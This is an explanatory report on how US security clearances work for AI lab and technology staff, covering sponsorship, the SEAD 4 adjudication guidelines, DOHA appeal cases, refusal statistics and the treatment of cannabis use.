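# Security clearances for AI lab and other technology staff: how eligibility is judged and how long it takes

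## What is a security clearance, and who can ask for one?

A security clearance is the US government's finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information. An AI laboratory tends to need clearances when it has a result, or an agency offers it a task, that the government treats as classified and that few of its staff may see. OpenAI already has a team that handles clearances. Its job advertisement for San Francisco and Washington, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes a job processing clearance requests, arranging briefings and keeping government records current, with a "high-volume operational queue". Applicants must already hold Top Secret eligibility.

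### The levels, and the approvals beside them

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, published as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage. The definitions don't specify where "serious" ends and "exceptionally grave" begins, so the choice of level depends a good deal on that official's judgment. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

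Under the order, even an alarming discovery by a lab can be classified only if the government owns or controls the information, or if it was produced by or for the government, and only if it concerns a listed subject. The listed subjects cover plenty of AI work, since they include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Basic research with no clear link to national security cannot be classified. If a lab used its own staff and money to find a new attack on a cipher, the attack would not obviously be classifiable, though the word "control" is open to interpretation. It could be classified if the lab found it under an agency contract. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

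Some information requires further approval in addition to a clearance level. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rule for companies that handle classified information, defines Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) as intelligence about sources, methods or analytical processes, which agencies must keep inside formal control systems. It defines a special access program as one that puts extra protection around particularly sensitive information of any kind. A person with Top Secret eligibility still needs separate approval for each.

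The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant their own clearances, called Q and L. These clearances govern access to Restricted Data, the legal term for information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. An L covers Restricted Data only up to the Confidential level, so anyone who needs Secret weapon-design data needs a Q.

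The government uses only two depths of investigation for all these labels. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, lists the numbered tiers being phased out and the names replacing them.

| Approval | What it can open | Older tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret | Information at that level or below | 3 | Moderate |
| L | Confidential Restricted Data; some other information up to Secret | 3 | Moderate |
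| Top Secret | Information at all three levels | 5 | High |
| Q | Restricted Data up to Top Secret; special nuclear material | 5 | High |
| SCI | Intelligence held in control systems | 5 | High |
| Special access program | That program's information | 5 for most | High for most |

### Eligibility and access

People use "clearance" to mean both eligibility and access. Eligibility is the government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Access is permission to see particular information. The eCFR defines an authorized person as someone who has a favorable eligibility finding, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. Need to know depends on the person's work, not their character. Someone who already holds the information decides whether the person requires it to do a job under a classified contract or program.

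A researcher who moves from a defense contractor to a lab with Top Secret eligibility intact therefore cannot see the lab's classified work on the basis of that eligibility alone. The lab needs a position that requires access, and the researcher needs a briefing and a reason to see that particular material. When someone moves to a job without classified work, the clearance may go inactive while the eligibility stays valid for a set period, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research organization RAND (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). Agencies also deliberately keep some people eligible without giving them access, because limiting how many people see a secret reduces the risk.

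### Why nobody can apply alone

An applicant for a security clearance must normally be a US citizen and cannot apply alone. A sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared company, has to ask the government to investigate the person and show that the job requires access to classified information. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, adds that a contractor may sponsor only its own staff, and only where access is essential to a classified contract. A machine-learning engineer therefore cannot get cleared in advance to be more employable, and a lab cannot clear its whole research division in case staff need access later. According to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, from the same blog, a company can submit a new hire before the first day of work, but the person must then start within 45 days of being granted eligibility.

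The company normally needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, which is a finding about the business as a legal entity, not a building. A company cannot apply for this clearance itself either. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and may do so as early as the bidding stage. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles the defense side of the program, then checks that the company has a legitimate need for classified information to perform a classified contract. According to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*, a company can be considered for a facility clearance only after the sponsorship request is approved.

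What the government then examines could be awkward for some AI labs. Under eCFR, the company must:

- be organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of lawful business conduct
- be free of foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that would make clearing it inconsistent with the national interest
- have three officials who hold eligibility personally: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider threat program

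The senior management official is the employee with ultimate authority over the facility's operations. At a lab, that would usually be someone near the top, and the company's clearance would then depend on that person's finances, travel and past drug use. Both security officials must be US citizens. A company with foreign funds among its investors must disclose them on a separate certificate and report material changes.

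Employees whom a lab needs to negotiate a classified contract can be vetted while the lab's own clearance is pending, but they can't see classified material until both they and the lab are cleared. The lab needs a separate approval of its safeguards before it can store classified documents. Some cleared companies have employees who read classified material only at government sites or on another contractor's premises.

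An agency can also grant access directly to an individual it designates, without going through a company. The contractor rule does not limit this power, and such grants fall outside the industrial program.

### One employee's case

For example, a cryptographer might work at a lab that already has its facility clearance and now has a contract that requires Secret access. The cryptographer's case goes through initiation, investigation and adjudication, and different people are in charge of each stage.

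The facility security officer, the employee who runs the lab's dealings with the clearance system, starts the process. The officer first checks whether the cryptographer already has eligibility, since one agency can accept another's finding. If not, the officer submits a request. The cryptographer gives fingerprints and completes the SF-86, the long questionnaire for national security positions, in an online system called eApp.

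The SF-86 covers an applicant's past addresses, employment history, foreign travel, close associates, relatives and foreign contacts. It also covers drug use, debts, police records and misuse of computer systems. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to answer every question and to use the comment boxes for context, because an omission counts as a serious breach of trust and can lead to refusal. They also note that the government expects people to answer in their own words and to take difficulties to a security office instead of an AI tool, which may be a new constraint for these applicants.

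A new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, will replace the SF-86. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, says DCSA began using it in April 2026 for people updating their forms after five years. DCSA collected a little over 300 completed questionnaires in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The target for using the new form in every kind of case is September 2027, so a new applicant in late 2026 should still expect the SF-86.

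The investigation is normally the longest stage. DCSA, which carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, handles the cryptographer's. Investigators compare the questionnaire with records, and may interview the applicant and people who know the applicant well. They record anything that raises a concern, and anything that lessens it, in a report of investigation, which they send on for a decision. They do not decide the case themselves, and the interview is not graded pass or fail.

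About two dozen other agencies also conduct clearance investigations, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the FBI. The National Security Agency has authority to run its own investigations too. According to press reports in December 2026, it was considering a clearance requirement for AI cryptography work. Some intelligence and law enforcement jobs also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological evaluation, but most clearances involve none of these.

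An adjudicator who took no part in the investigation weighs the report against the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), the government-wide standard, and grants or refuses eligibility. In most industry cases the adjudicator works for DCSA, which also conducts the investigation but with separate staff. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)*, the agency makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions.

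If the government finds the cryptographer eligible, it records the decision in a database. The cryptographer then signs the nondisclosure agreement, attends a briefing, and can start reading classified material that they have a need to know. Automated record checks continue from then on.

If the adjudicator still has concerns after reviewing the file, the applicant receives a statement of reasons and may respond to it. A contested industry case can go to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), whose judges hear the evidence and publish their decisions. Those decisions are the best public record of how the guidelines are applied in practice.

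The Director of National Intelligence is the government's Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy for all agencies and oversees how well they apply it. A lab's security officer would ordinarily deal with DCSA or the agency that wants the work done.

### How many people hold eligibility

The most recent government-wide count is about 5.4 million people as of October 1, 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The total includes people eligible to hold a sensitive position, even if the job doesn't involve classified information. About 5 million of them were with the Department of Defense or contractors associated with it.

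An older but more detailed count comes from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, about 1.38 million of them at Top Secret, and 2,949,756 of the total had access. At least 1.03 million of those eligible were contractors, the category that lab staff would join. About 92 percent of these contractors had access, compared with 59 percent of government and military personnel. This difference fits the sponsorship rule, since a company can request clearances only for people it has classified work for, while the armed forces clear many people in case they are needed.

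Newer figures cover only one department. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) charts eligibility in the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, excluding four of its intelligence agencies. The trade site ClearanceJobs puts that series at roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, and puts the number with access at between 2.2 and 2.4 million in recent years. The eligibility figure overstates the size of the cleared workforce because it includes people who have left their jobs but whose eligibility has not yet lapsed.

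None of these totals is exact. GAO tested 305 statistics that seven agencies' clearance programs produced for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. The number of adjudications completed each year is more useful than these totals for judging what a few thousand lab employees would add. DCSA completed about 722,800 in fiscal 2025.

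## How does the government decide who is trustworthy?

Adjudicators throughout the government use one document, ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4, 2017). The Director of National Intelligence signed it in December 2016, and it took effect the following June. It replaced guidelines from 1997, according to the Department of Energy. SEAD 4 covers civil servants, military personnel, contractors, consultants and grant holders. It applies to eligibility for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) and Restricted Data as well as for Secret and Top Secret information. A lab's cryptographer is therefore judged by the same written criteria as a CIA analyst, though the CIA may add its own hiring standards.

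Under that test, an adjudicator may grant eligibility only if all the information about the person shows that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and any doubt counts against the applicant.

### The 13 guidelines

SEAD 4 sorts the possible grounds for doubt under 13 headings.

| Guideline | What worries the government |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for acts against the country, or for groups that use force or illegal means against its governments |
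| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or property abroad that could divide loyalty or give someone leverage |
| C. Foreign preference | Conduct that puts another country first |
| D. Sexual behavior | Crime, poor judgment or exposure to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking and lack of candor |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled taxes, unexplained wealth |
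| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that leads to bad judgment or loss of control |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, and misuse of legal ones |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses that cast doubt on willingness to obey the law |
| K. Handling protected information | Carelessness with, or defiance of, the rules for sensitive material |
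| L. Outside activities | Work or service for others that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access to computer systems, or misuse of them |

Each guideline has the same three parts: a paragraph on why the subject matters, a list of conditions that may disqualify an applicant, and a list of conditions that could mitigate the concern. Guideline G, for example, covers alcohol because excessive drinking often leads to questionable judgment or a failure to control impulses. It lists seven conditions that can count against an applicant, including a drunk-driving incident, binge drinking to the point of impaired judgment, and ignoring treatment advice after a diagnosis. Four conditions can count in the applicant's favor: the incident was old or isolated and is unlikely to recur, the applicant has admitted the problem and changed their habits, the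 applicant is making progress in treatment, or the applicant has completed it.

The text doesn't give a number of years after which a drunk-driving arrest stops mattering, so the adjudicator has to decide how much time is enough for each person.

Adjudicators may not hold sexual orientation against anyone, and they may not draw a negative inference solely from mental health counseling. People who have seen a therapist often worry that it will count against them, but the figures suggest that they need not worry much. DCSA's *Mental Health and Your Security Clearance Eligibility* reports 62 refusals or revocations for psychological concerns among 5.4 million adjudicative actions from 2012 to 2020. That is fewer than one in a thousand even among the roughly 97,000 actions that involved a psychological issue.

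The count appears to leave out people who had another problem besides a psychological condition. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post by Jones on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, lists 12 refusals or revocations on psychological grounds alone from 2012 to 2018, and 380 on psychological grounds combined with other grounds. Failing to follow prescribed treatment can itself be disqualifying.

### Why the result is a judgment

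An adjudicator doesn't add up the conditions that apply. Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator weighs all reliable information about someone, past and present, good and bad, with nine factors in mind:

- the nature, extent and seriousness of the conduct
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
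- how far participation was voluntary
- rehabilitation or other permanent change
- the motive
- the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
- the likelihood that it will continue or happen again

The factors have no fixed weights, and there is no passing score. Suppose two engineers each have a drunk-driving arrest. One was 20 at the time, listed it on the form, and has had no trouble in the nine years since. The other was arrested last spring, after a doctor had diagnosed alcohol use disorder and recommended abstinence. Both meet the same disqualifying condition, but only the first has much mitigating evidence.

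The government can refuse a clearance over a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment, even if the concerns under any single guideline would not be enough. A single serious matter can also be enough, however old. ODNI calls the outcome an "overall common sense judgment", but the Bond Amendment, a federal statute, sets a few firm prohibitions, chiefly on clearing people who currently use drugs unlawfully.

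Adjudicators also have options between outright approval and refusal. They can approve someone with a warning that another incident may end their eligibility. They can also recommend approval with conditions where the facts would justify refusal but the specific risk is manageable. According to Jones, DCSA offers conditional eligibility under five guidelines: sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. The list does not include personal conduct, the guideline that covers lying. If the applicant doesn't return the paperwork for conditional eligibility within 20 days, the case closes without a decision.

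### Guideline E: personal conduct

Guideline E covers questionable judgment, dishonesty and unwillingness to follow rules, with special attention to candor during the vetting itself. Two things will "normally" lead to refusal or end the process. One is failing, without reasonable cause, to cooperate with required steps such as the interview, the forms or an authorized polygraph. The other is refusing to give full and truthful answers to investigators or security officials. This is stronger language than the "may be disqualifying" that introduces the ordinary conditions, which under Guideline E are:

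- deliberately omitting, concealing or falsifying relevant facts on the SF-86 or a similar form
- deliberately misleading an employer, investigator, security official or evaluating clinician
- adverse information in several areas that together suggests the person is untrustworthy
- adverse information that no other guideline covers, such as violent behavior, a pattern of rule violations or the release of proprietary information
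- conduct, or concealment of conduct, that exposes the person to blackmail
- breaking a written commitment made to an employer as a condition of employment
- association with people involved in crime

Some of these could matter for lab staff who have never seen classified information. An engineer who passed unreleased model details to a journalist may have released proprietary information and broken a confidentiality agreement. Guideline E has no exemption for leaks made out of concern for public safety, although motive is one of the nine whole-person factors.

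A false answer on the SF-86 can do more harm than the fact it hides, partly because the lie is recent. For example, an applicant might have misused a friend's prescription stimulants a few times in college, five years ago. If the applicant lists this, the adjudicator sees brief conduct by a young person, mitigated by the time that has passed. Deliberately leaving it out means the applicant has lied to the government this year, as an adult seeking a clearance. Anyone who knows about the drug use could also threaten to reveal it. Investigators depend heavily on what applicants tell them, and ODNI treats intentional falsification as a possible predictor of how someone will protect national security.

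An omission is falsification only if it is deliberate. Someone who forgets an address or misreads a question has made a mistake, which may need explaining.

An applicant who has lied can still mitigate the concern, most effectively by correcting the record promptly and in good faith before being confronted with the facts. Admitting something after an investigator has produced the court record helps much less. Bad advice from a lawyer or security professional can also help excuse an omission, provided the applicant cooperated fully after learning the advice was wrong. Other mitigating conditions cover minor or old offenses, counseling or other efforts to change the behavior, steps that remove the risk of blackmail, unreliable allegations, and criminal associations that were innocent or have ended.

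*ISCR Case No. 25-00900* (Hogan, 2026), a DOHA decision, shows that an applicant can correct an omission weeks later and still get credit for it. The applicant was a 30-year-old contractor employee with several computer certifications. During a polygraph on February 22, 2023, he did not disclose his marijuana use because he feared for his clearance. He told the examiner on May 2, before a second polygraph began. Although ten weeks had passed, Hogan accepted the disclosure as prompt and in good faith, and found that it reduced or removed any hold someone might have had over him.

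The applicant had also failed to mention a former girlfriend, a Philippine citizen. Hogan decided that point in his favor because the relationship was over and the record didn't show that the examiner had asked. The correction mitigated the concealment, but the applicant still lost the case because he had bought and used marijuana while holding a clearance.

It is hard to say how often dishonesty decides cases. Jones describes a 2017 letter from the Defense Security Service, which then ran industrial security, about 486 refusals of contractor staff. Finances figured in 378 of them and personal conduct in 102. All 486 people had received an earlier decision on temporary eligibility, so they were not a typical group. Money was also by far the most common issue in an undated ClearanceJobs tally of 627 published cases, but the drug cases usually involved people who had hidden their use or intended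 to continue. Serious debts are therefore probably a larger risk to an applicant than dishonesty, but with a little old drug use, whether the applicant discloses it on the form may well matter more than the use itself.

### How a contested case proceeds

If a DCSA adjudicator can't find in favor of a contractor's employee, the agency drafts a statement of reasons, which DOHA's lawyers check before it goes out. DOHA is independent of DCSA and reports to the department's general counsel. Its director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told a March 2026 meeting of the government and industry committee on industrial security that DOHA had reviewed 1,024 statements in the past calendar year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong (NISPPAC, 2026). That error rate of nearly 9 percent is high for documents that can lead to people losing their jobs, though it is also a sign that the check works.

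Applicants must admit or deny each allegation in writing, normally within 20 days of receiving the statement. They may choose either a hearing or a decision based on the written file. At a hearing, a government lawyer called Department Counsel presents the case for refusal. Applicants may bring a lawyer, testify, call their own witnesses and cross-examine the government's.

The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 25-00958* (Harvey, 2026) was a 44-year-old building automation engineer and programmer who had held a clearance since 2014.

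| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2024 | The applicant completes the questionnaire |
| February 17, 2025 | A DCSA investigator interviews him |
| August 19, 2025 | DCSA issues the statement of reasons |
| September 4, 2025 | He answers it |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | All DOHA judges are on furlough during the government shutdown |
| November 24, 2025 | Department Counsel is ready to proceed |
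| December 1, 2025 | The case goes to Judge Harvey |
| January 12, 2026 | Hearing by video |
| January 22, 2026 | DOHA receives the transcript |
| February 12, 2026 | Harvey refuses eligibility |

The whole case took 441 days, 264 of them before the statement of reasons. The shutdown accounted for 43 of the remaining 177 days. Other cases move more slowly. The applicant before Hogan waited 25 months after applying to receive his statement of reasons.

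The burden of proof favors the government. Department Counsel must prove disputed facts, but only by "substantial evidence", which is more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. The applicant must then prove mitigation and carries the final burden of persuading the judge. The engineer admitted most of the facts, so his hearing was mainly about mitigation.

The statement listed the engineer's delinquent debts of about $87,600, his marijuana use while he held a clearance, and his loss of a job after a failed drug test. He had paid or settled many of the debts with help from a $70,000 loan from his employer. Harvey found the financial concern mitigated and the personal conduct concern, which rested on the lost job, refuted. The marijuana concern remained. The engineer's accounts of when he started using it varied between January 2021 and January 2022, and at the hearing he at first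 described about a month of use. Three coworkers had vouched for him, but one unmitigated guideline was enough to refuse him a clearance.

Either side can then appeal to DOHA's Appeal Board. Under Defense Department Directive 5220.6, which governs industry cases, the notice of appeal is due within 15 days of the decision. The board takes no new evidence, so applicants need to give the judge every receipt and tax record before the decision. The board looks for findings that lack support in the record and rulings that are arbitrary or contrary to law, and it can affirm the decision, reverse it or send it back to the judge. Someone who loses can normally reapply after a year.

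Contractor employees have had these hearing rights since 1960, when President Eisenhower created them after the Supreme Court's decision in *Greene v. McElroy*. Military personnel and the Defense Department's own civilians still have weaker protections, so a lab employee is better protected than a department official doing similar work.

For SCI access, the agency that controls the intelligence makes its own decision. In the case before Hogan, the agency removed the man's SCI access 23 days after his admission but left his Secret access in place while the larger case went on. Lab staff doing cryptography for an intelligence agency would probably need SCI access, and losing it could end their work on the project long before a DOHA judge heard the case.

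### What the courts will review

Courts rarely reconsider the merits of a refusal. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine facility, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, could not review the reasons for the refusal. The Court reasoned that the president, as commander in chief, controls access to national security information, and that the responsible agencies should predict whether someone will compromise it.

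DOHA judges routinely cite the case. Harvey quotes its statement that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and Hogan quotes its instruction that decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Courts have since agreed to hear claims that an agency broke its own procedures, and some constitutional claims. They generally won't decide whether an adjudicator gave too much weight to a debt or a relative abroad, so in practice the Appeal Board is an industry applicant's last chance to argue about that.

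### How often the government refuses or revokes eligibility

The government doesn't publish a clear, current refusal rate. The newest official figure comes from Russell-Hunter, who told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. He didn't say how many cases that covered or over what period. The older figures are more detailed, but they measure different things.

| Population | Refused or revoked | Out of | Source |
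|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance cases, as described in March 2026 | About 2% not favorable | Applications and reinvestigations; number not given | NISPPAC |
| Defense Department, fiscal 2021 | 1,810 (0.22%) | 836,461 cases, including job suitability and credential decisions | Jones |
| National Security Agency, fiscal 2015 | 6.1% refused, 2.3% revoked | Initial cases for refusals, reinvestigations for revocations; numbers not published | Jones |
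| CIA, fiscal 2015 | 8.5% refused, 0.5% revoked | As above | Jones |
| FBI, fiscal 2015 | 0.1% refused, 2.0% revoked | As above | Jones |

The top two rows differ by a factor of nine, possibly because they count different stages. In fiscal 2021 the department sent about 16,380 preliminary letters proposing refusal or revocation, equal to 1.96 percent of that year's caseload. The 2 percent may therefore be close to the share of people who receive such a letter, and the 0.22 percent the share who receive a final refusal or revocation. This is a guess, since the department didn't explain how it counted the letters. Some people who received a letter may have changed jobs or given up before a final decision.

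The intelligence agencies' rates were much higher. The year before, the National Security Agency refused 9.2 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). These figures are a decade old. Some defense intelligence agencies decided initial cases only for their own civilian staff, so their rates may be a poor guide to rates for contractors. The FBI's rate may be low partly because it could drop applicants during a suitability review without recording a clearance refusal. None of the rates include people who withdrew early or whose employer never put them forward.

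More recent comparisons aren't available because the government-wide series ended with fiscal 2019, when ODNI blanked out the values. Federal law, as reproduced by Justia, still requires a report to Congress with the percentage of investigations that end in refusal or revocation. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, someone asked whether DCSA would publish rejection rates for applicants, and the certified minutes list the question as open (NISPPAC, 2026).

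Better publication of clearance statistics would help only if the underlying data improved. GAO checked the statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found problems, including in the number of completed adjudications, which is needed to calculate any refusal rate. According to Jones, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had reported 839 Top Secret adjudications for contractors, but its own case records showed 142.

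### Are the decisions consistent, and do they predict betrayal?

Critics often say that the outcome depends on who reads the file. The wording of SEAD 4 makes this plausible, since two careful people could disagree about whether three years is a long time. Inconsistent practice between agencies helped lead to the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reforms in 2018. That year GAO put the clearance process on its High-Risk List, partly because the government lacked measures of investigation quality.

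The gap between the CIA's refusal rate and the FBI's doesn't prove that adjudicators are inconsistent, because the two agencies had different applicants and recorded cases differently. A fair test would give the same files to several adjudicators and compare their decisions, but the published statistics include no such comparison. ODNI sends teams to about 30 agencies or parts of agencies each year to review case files and check that staff follow policy, but two adjudicators can both follow the policy and still disagree. The two 2026 decisions are weak evidence of consistency. Both applicants had used marijuana while cleared and stopped in early 2023, and two different judges refused them within three weeks of each other.

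Another criticism is that little evidence connects the guidelines to later betrayal. SEAD 4 has no figures for how much a debt or a foreign relative raises the risk. The data would be hard to collect, because nobody can learn how many of the people refused a clearance would have betrayed secrets if they had received one.

Betrayal is also so rare that even a very good test would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that 42 of the 4.2 million people eligible in 2019, or one in 100,000, would give away secrets. A test that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 2 percent of everyone else would flag about 38 people who would give away secrets and about 84,000 who would not.

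Known spies sometimes fit the guidelines. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, drank heavily and paid cash for an expensive house. Both are warning signs now described in Guidelines F and G. But Ames held a clearance throughout, so the government failed to notice and act on the signs. We also can't tell from the traits of known spies how many loyal employees share them.

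The best defense of the system is that it tries to exclude not only spies but also people who are careless with rules or whom a foreign service could easily pressure. Debts and concealed conduct are relevant to that purpose even if few debtors ever commit espionage. Harvey says the decisions concern potential risk, not actual compromise, and that a refusal implies nothing about the applicant's loyalty. A points system would have the same trouble predicting rare events and could not consider context.

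In his remarks to NISPPAC, Russell-Hunter defended the process as fair. Contractor employees hear the evidence against them, can challenge witnesses, and get an answer on the record before they lose eligibility. These steps protect against arbitrary decisions, but they don't show that the guidelines identify the right people, because a judge can fairly apply guidelines that are poor predictors of trustworthiness.

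The guidelines may soon change. At the same meeting, the industry spokesman, Isaiah Rivers, reported that ODNI was revising SEAD 4 with industry's participation.

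## Does cannabis use rule an applicant out?

Past cannabis use does not by itself rule an applicant out, but current use does. Adjudicators go by federal law, which still prohibits recreational use, even though California and many other states let adults buy marijuana for that purpose. ClearanceJobs' *Drug Use and Its Impact on Security Clearance Eligibility* (2025) warns that someone who has obeyed state law has not necessarily obeyed federal law.

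It depends largely on when the person used it. Suppose three engineers have each taken cannabis gummies a few times. The first stopped two years before her lab sponsored her for a clearance. She has to list the use, because the SF-86 covers illegal drugs taken in the past seven years, but an adjudicator can fairly easily excuse it. The second took one a month after signing the form. He already knew the government was vetting him, so his promise to stop is harder to believe. The third took them while she had access to classified information. The SF-86 has no time limit for reporting drug use while cleared, so she may have to explain it for the rest of her career.

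### What Guideline H covers

In SEAD 4, ODNI gives two reasons for worrying about drugs. They can impair a person physically or psychologically, and using them illegally casts doubt on the person's willingness to follow laws and rules. The second reason applies even to someone who only ever used cannabis at home on a Saturday. Under Guideline H, these facts may disqualify an applicant:

- any substance misuse, which includes illegal use of a controlled substance and misuse of prescription drugs
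- a positive test for an illegal drug
- illegal possession, including growing, buying or selling, or possession of drug paraphernalia
- a clinician's diagnosis of substance use disorder
- failure to complete a prescribed treatment program
- any illegal drug use while the person has access to classified information or holds a sensitive position
- a stated intention to continue, or failure to commit "clearly and convincingly" to stopping

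The first condition has no minimum amount, so a single gummy is enough to raise the issue. The condition about cleared people refers to access, not eligibility, so it may not cover a person who is eligible but has no classified work. The first condition would still apply to them.

Four conditions can mitigate the concern. The first applies when the use was so long ago, so infrequent or in such unusual circumstances that it is unlikely to happen again. The second applies when the applicant has acknowledged the problem, acted to overcome it and established a pattern of abstinence. The third covers misuse of drugs that a doctor prescribed during a severe or prolonged illness, and the fourth covers successful completion of treatment with a favorable prognosis.

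ODNI lists three kinds of evidence for a pattern of abstinence, which are cutting ties with associates who use drugs, avoiding the places where the drug use happened, and signing a statement of intent to abstain. The first two could be awkward for someone whose friends and colleagues all use cannabis, but an applicant doesn't need all three, and other evidence can count.

In the statement of intent, the applicant promises to abstain from all drug involvement and misuse, and accepts that any future involvement is grounds for revoking eligibility. According to ClearanceJobs' *How a Drug Involvement Statement of Intent Can Help Clearance Applicants* (2025), people are often unsure how and when to provide one. A statement is probably more persuasive if the applicant provides it before the government threatens refusal, but it can't make up for drug use as recent as last month.

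### The Bond Amendment

Guideline H gives adjudicators discretion, but Congress limited it in January 2008. The Bond Amendment (50 U.S.C. § 3343) bars agency heads from granting or renewing a clearance for "an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict". It applies to federal employees, serving military personnel and employees of federal contractors. According to *Bond Amendment*, a Defense Security Service notice, the law replaced the Smith Amendment and extended similar restrictions to all federal agencies.

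Agencies cannot waive the ban on current users, so a cryptographer who uses cannabis on weekends is ineligible even if an agency badly needs their skills. ODNI also applies the ban to people in sensitive positions who never see classified information. Anyone affected can use the agency's normal review procedures, for example to argue that they are no longer a user.

ODNI's guidance on the amendment defines "addict" and "controlled substance" but not "unlawful user", so it is unclear how recently someone must have used cannabis to count as one. Someone who used it last weekend clearly counts and someone who stopped five years ago clearly doesn't, but the status of someone who stopped two or three months ago is uncertain.

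Security offices read the term broadly in two Energy Department cases. In *PSH-25-0029* (2025), a person admitted in June 2024 to having used cocaine twice between that March and May, and the local security office invoked the Bond Amendment as well as Guideline H. In *PSH-26-0029* (2026), the office again relied on both, citing a positive drug test and illegal use while the person had access to classified information. So a security office may treat a couple of recent uses as current use, and the ban may not be limited to habitual users.

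The amendment also limits access to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data for people who served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonorable discharge, and people whom an authority has found mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive these limits in deserving cases. None of the limits concerns drug use as such, so a researcher seeking SCI access faces the same statutory rule on cannabis as one seeking Secret. The agency that controls the intelligence may still judge the same history more strictly.

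### The December 2021 memorandum

As states legalized cannabis, agencies kept asking the Director of National Intelligence how to treat it. Avril Haines, then the director, signed a clarification on December 21, 2021, according to ClearanceJobs' *Director of National Intelligence Gives Clarification on Marijuana Issues and Clearance Holders* (2022). It is still the Security Executive Agent's latest guidance on cannabis. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reproduces the text, which covers past use, CBD products and investments.

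Haines told agencies that past marijuana use may be "relevant to adjudications but not determinative". Adjudicators should apply the whole-person concept and consider how often the person used marijuana and whether they can show that they are unlikely to use it again, for example by signing an attestation. ClearanceJobs called this a significant step away from the earlier expectation of one or two years' abstinence. Haines did not specify a new period, so an applicant who stopped six months ago has a better argument than before but no guarantee.

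She also encouraged agencies to tell prospective staff to stop using marijuana once vetting begins, which she defined as when the applicant signs the SF-86. That is late for a warning, because an applicant who used cannabis the night before signing would have followed the advice but would still have very recent use to explain. A lab that wants people cleared would do better to raise the subject before it chooses whom to put forward.

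CBD is a compound in cannabis that doesn't cause a high, and shops sell it in oils and sweets. Haines treated hemp products with no more than 0.3 percent THC, the main intoxicating compound, as outside the federal definition of marijuana. But she warned that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't certify the THC content of these products and that some contain more than the amount on the label. A person could therefore buy an oil that looks legal and fail a drug test. In November 2025 Congress passed a narrower definition of hemp, due to take effect a year later, so a product that was legal in 2021 may not be legal under the new definition.

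The rules on marijuana investments may matter more to well-paid engineers than to most applicants. Under the memorandum, knowingly and directly investing in marijuana growers or retailers can count against a person, because it may reflect poor judgment and an unwillingness to follow the law. If the investment is indirect, for instance through a diversified mutual fund traded on a US exchange, adjudicators should presume that the person did not knowingly invest in marijuana and should disregard the investment. An angel investment in a dispensary chain is clearly direct and an index fund is clearly indirect, but a stake in a small private venture fund is harder to classify, especially if the fund tells its investors what it owns.

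The memorandum can also count against people. In a 2026 decision, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals cited it to support the points that federal law on marijuana had not changed and that people with clearances may not use controlled substances.

### What rescheduling changed

The Controlled Substances Act puts drugs in five schedules, and Congress placed marijuana in Schedule I, the most restricted. On December 18, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to speed up moving it to Schedule III. The National Law Review identifies the order as Executive Order 14370 and reports that the Biden administration proposed the same move in 2024 but did not complete it.

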